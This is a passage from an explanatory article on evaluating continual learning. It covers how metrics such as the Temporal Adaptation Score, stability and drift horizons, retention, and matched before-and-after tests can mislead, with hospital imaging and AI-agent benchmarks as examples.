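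A weak fresh model also makes an old one look good. On the portraits, simple fine-tuning and a continual-learning method called A-GEM both had an average TAS of 96.2%, although fine-tuning was 92.4% accurate on later years and A-GEM only 87.2%. A-GEM's fresh models were also worse, so the ratio was the same. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their language benchmark by comparing every model with the same late oracle, though that oracle has the benefit of hindsight.

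The next table gives results for four of the six methods on satellite images. SI (Synaptic Intelligence) discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier data. The horizons use δ = 0.6 and κ = 15 points.

| Method | Own year | Later years | TAS | Stability Horizon | Drift Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream pipeline | 32.8% | 21.3% | 63.4% | 2.9 years | 6.1 years |
| SI | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% | 4.8 years | 6.0 years |
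| Fine-tuning | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% | 5.1 years | 6.4 years |
| A-GEM | 16.2% | 6.9% | 42.9% | 1.7 years | 6.3 years |

The stream pipeline has the highest accuracy in its own year, but TAS and the Stability Horizon show that its performance degrades badly over time. However, SI has a higher TAS than fine-tuning even though fine-tuning is slightly more accurate on later years. This is because fine-tuning's fresh models are better, which makes its old models look worse by comparison.

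The Drift Horizons provide little information about the methods. Iovine and colleagues interpret the similar values as a common limit of about six years, after which adaptation becomes ineffective. However, they followed each model for only six years and recorded a 7 if it never crossed the threshold. For fine-tuning, eight of the ten starting years have a 7, so the average of 6.4 mostly reflects the length of the test.

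### What each approach needs and misses

Despite its name, the Temporal Adaptation Score measures how well a model lasts without adapting. This becomes clear when learning is written in the same notation. Provided that the cap doesn't apply,

learning at t+1 = A(t+1,t+1) − A(t,t+1) = A(t+1,t+1) × [1 − g(t,t+1)]

The more an update improves the model, the lower the ratio g. A hospital whose yearly updates work very well could therefore have a low TAS, while one whose updates do nothing could have a TAS of 100%. TAS is useful for deciding how long a model can go without an update, but not for deciding whether the updates worked.

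| Measurement | Scores needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and potential | Previous model on old and current data, new model on current data | Damage from earlier updates |
| Retention | New model on all earlier data | Whether earlier versions did better |
| TAS and Stability Horizon | Old and fresh models on later data | Weak fresh models |
| Drift Horizon | Old model on its own and later data | Whether the data became harder |

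With five versions, the full table has 25 scores. Learning and potential use nine of them and retention uses another ten, so filling in the remaining six takes little extra work and supports both approaches. Because every model is tested on every dataset, the evaluator must make sure that no patient used to train any version appears in any test set.

All these measurements need labels. The hospital can compute learning and potential as soon as it has labelled the current films, but it can compute TAS only after later periods have passed and it has trained models on them.

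Neither approach measures how much improvement was possible, which still takes a comparison with an amply trained oracle.

### When an old model or old data are gone

If privacy rules force the hospital to delete last year's films, it can still calculate learning and potential. Learning uses only current data, and potential also needs the old model's score on last year's films, which the hospital has on record. The hospital can't calculate retention, because that requires running the new model on the deleted films. As a substitute, it could look for current patients who resemble the old ones, for instance at the satellite clinic that still uses the old scanner.

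Losing the old model is worse, since its score on the new films is the missing piece of evidence. This can happen when a supplier replaces its software without offering the earlier version. If the old films survive, the hospital can split the change in a different way, by testing the new model on them:

S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_{V−1} | D_{V−1})
= [S(M_V | D_{V−1}) − S(M_{V−1} | D_{V−1})] + [S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_V | D_{V−1})]

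The first bracket measures how much the model improved on the old films, and the second measures how much easier the new films are for the new model. These values can differ sharply from learning and potential. In DIDSR's example, model 3 outperforms model 2 by 0.7 on dataset 3 but by only 0.2 on dataset 2. Dataset 3 is harder than dataset 2 for model 2 (by 0.4) but easier for model 3 (by 0.1). Which dataset is easier can therefore depend on the model when models have different strengths, and an improvement on old films is only indirect evidence of adaptation to new ones.

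If the hospital has kept the old training data and code, it can retrain the old version, preferably several times to see how much the scores vary between runs. If it has neither the old model nor the old films, it can estimate difficulty only with a substitute, such as a simple model that it has run unchanged on every dataset. Bishi and colleagues used a historical average as the substitute for traffic data. The substitute may do badly on different films than the old model would, so it gives a rough correction at best.

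The easiest safeguard is to run the old and new versions on the same films before retiring the old one. If a model updates with every batch, it may have thousands of versions, and saving the original and regular checkpoints is enough.

### Why a rising score is not enough

Recent tests of AI agents face the same problem, although these agents usually adapt by rewriting saved notes while the underlying model stays fixed. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, gave agents a series of tasks in simulated workplaces whose rules changed without notice. In the series with three changes, the average score over the four tasks after each change rose from 68.6 to 70.5 to 72.5. The tasks and changes were different each time, so Huang and colleagues reject the interpretation that the agents adapted faster after each change.

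They therefore ran each series twice, once keeping the agent's notes between tasks and once erasing them. When a change affected how resources were organised, the advantage from keeping notes fell by 36 points and almost fully recovered by the fourth affected task. When a change affected which tools worked, the advantage fell by 37 points and was still 9 points short of full recovery at that point. Subtracting the second run's results removes some but not all of the effect of task difficulty, since a hard task may affect the two runs differently.

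Repeating the same test before and after an update gives more control. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends matched tests before and after a change, along with a check that unaffected abilities survive. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, do this with trading agents in markets where a learned rule stops holding. They test each agent on the same hidden episode before it has seen the new rule and again after each of two updates. With Y_k for the score after update k, and the rule changing after the third, the gain from the first new example is

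(Y_4 − Y_3) − (Y_4^frozen − Y_3^frozen)

The second bracket is the change in score for an agent that never updates. Subtracting it removes changes that are not due to learning. After two updates, seven of the nine methods had a positive average gain, but Lin and colleagues concluded that none adapted reliably.

Even a large lead over a frozen model can come from patterns in the order of the data. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, tested models on a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes. A rule that ignored the photographs and repeated the last label was right about 50% of the time, because pictures of the same landmark tended to arrive together. A network designed to exploit this scored 82% on the next photographs but only 5% on held-out photographs from the stream's past. Hammoud and colleagues therefore test models on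 photographs from later in the stream, just far enough ahead that recent labels no longer help to predict theirs.
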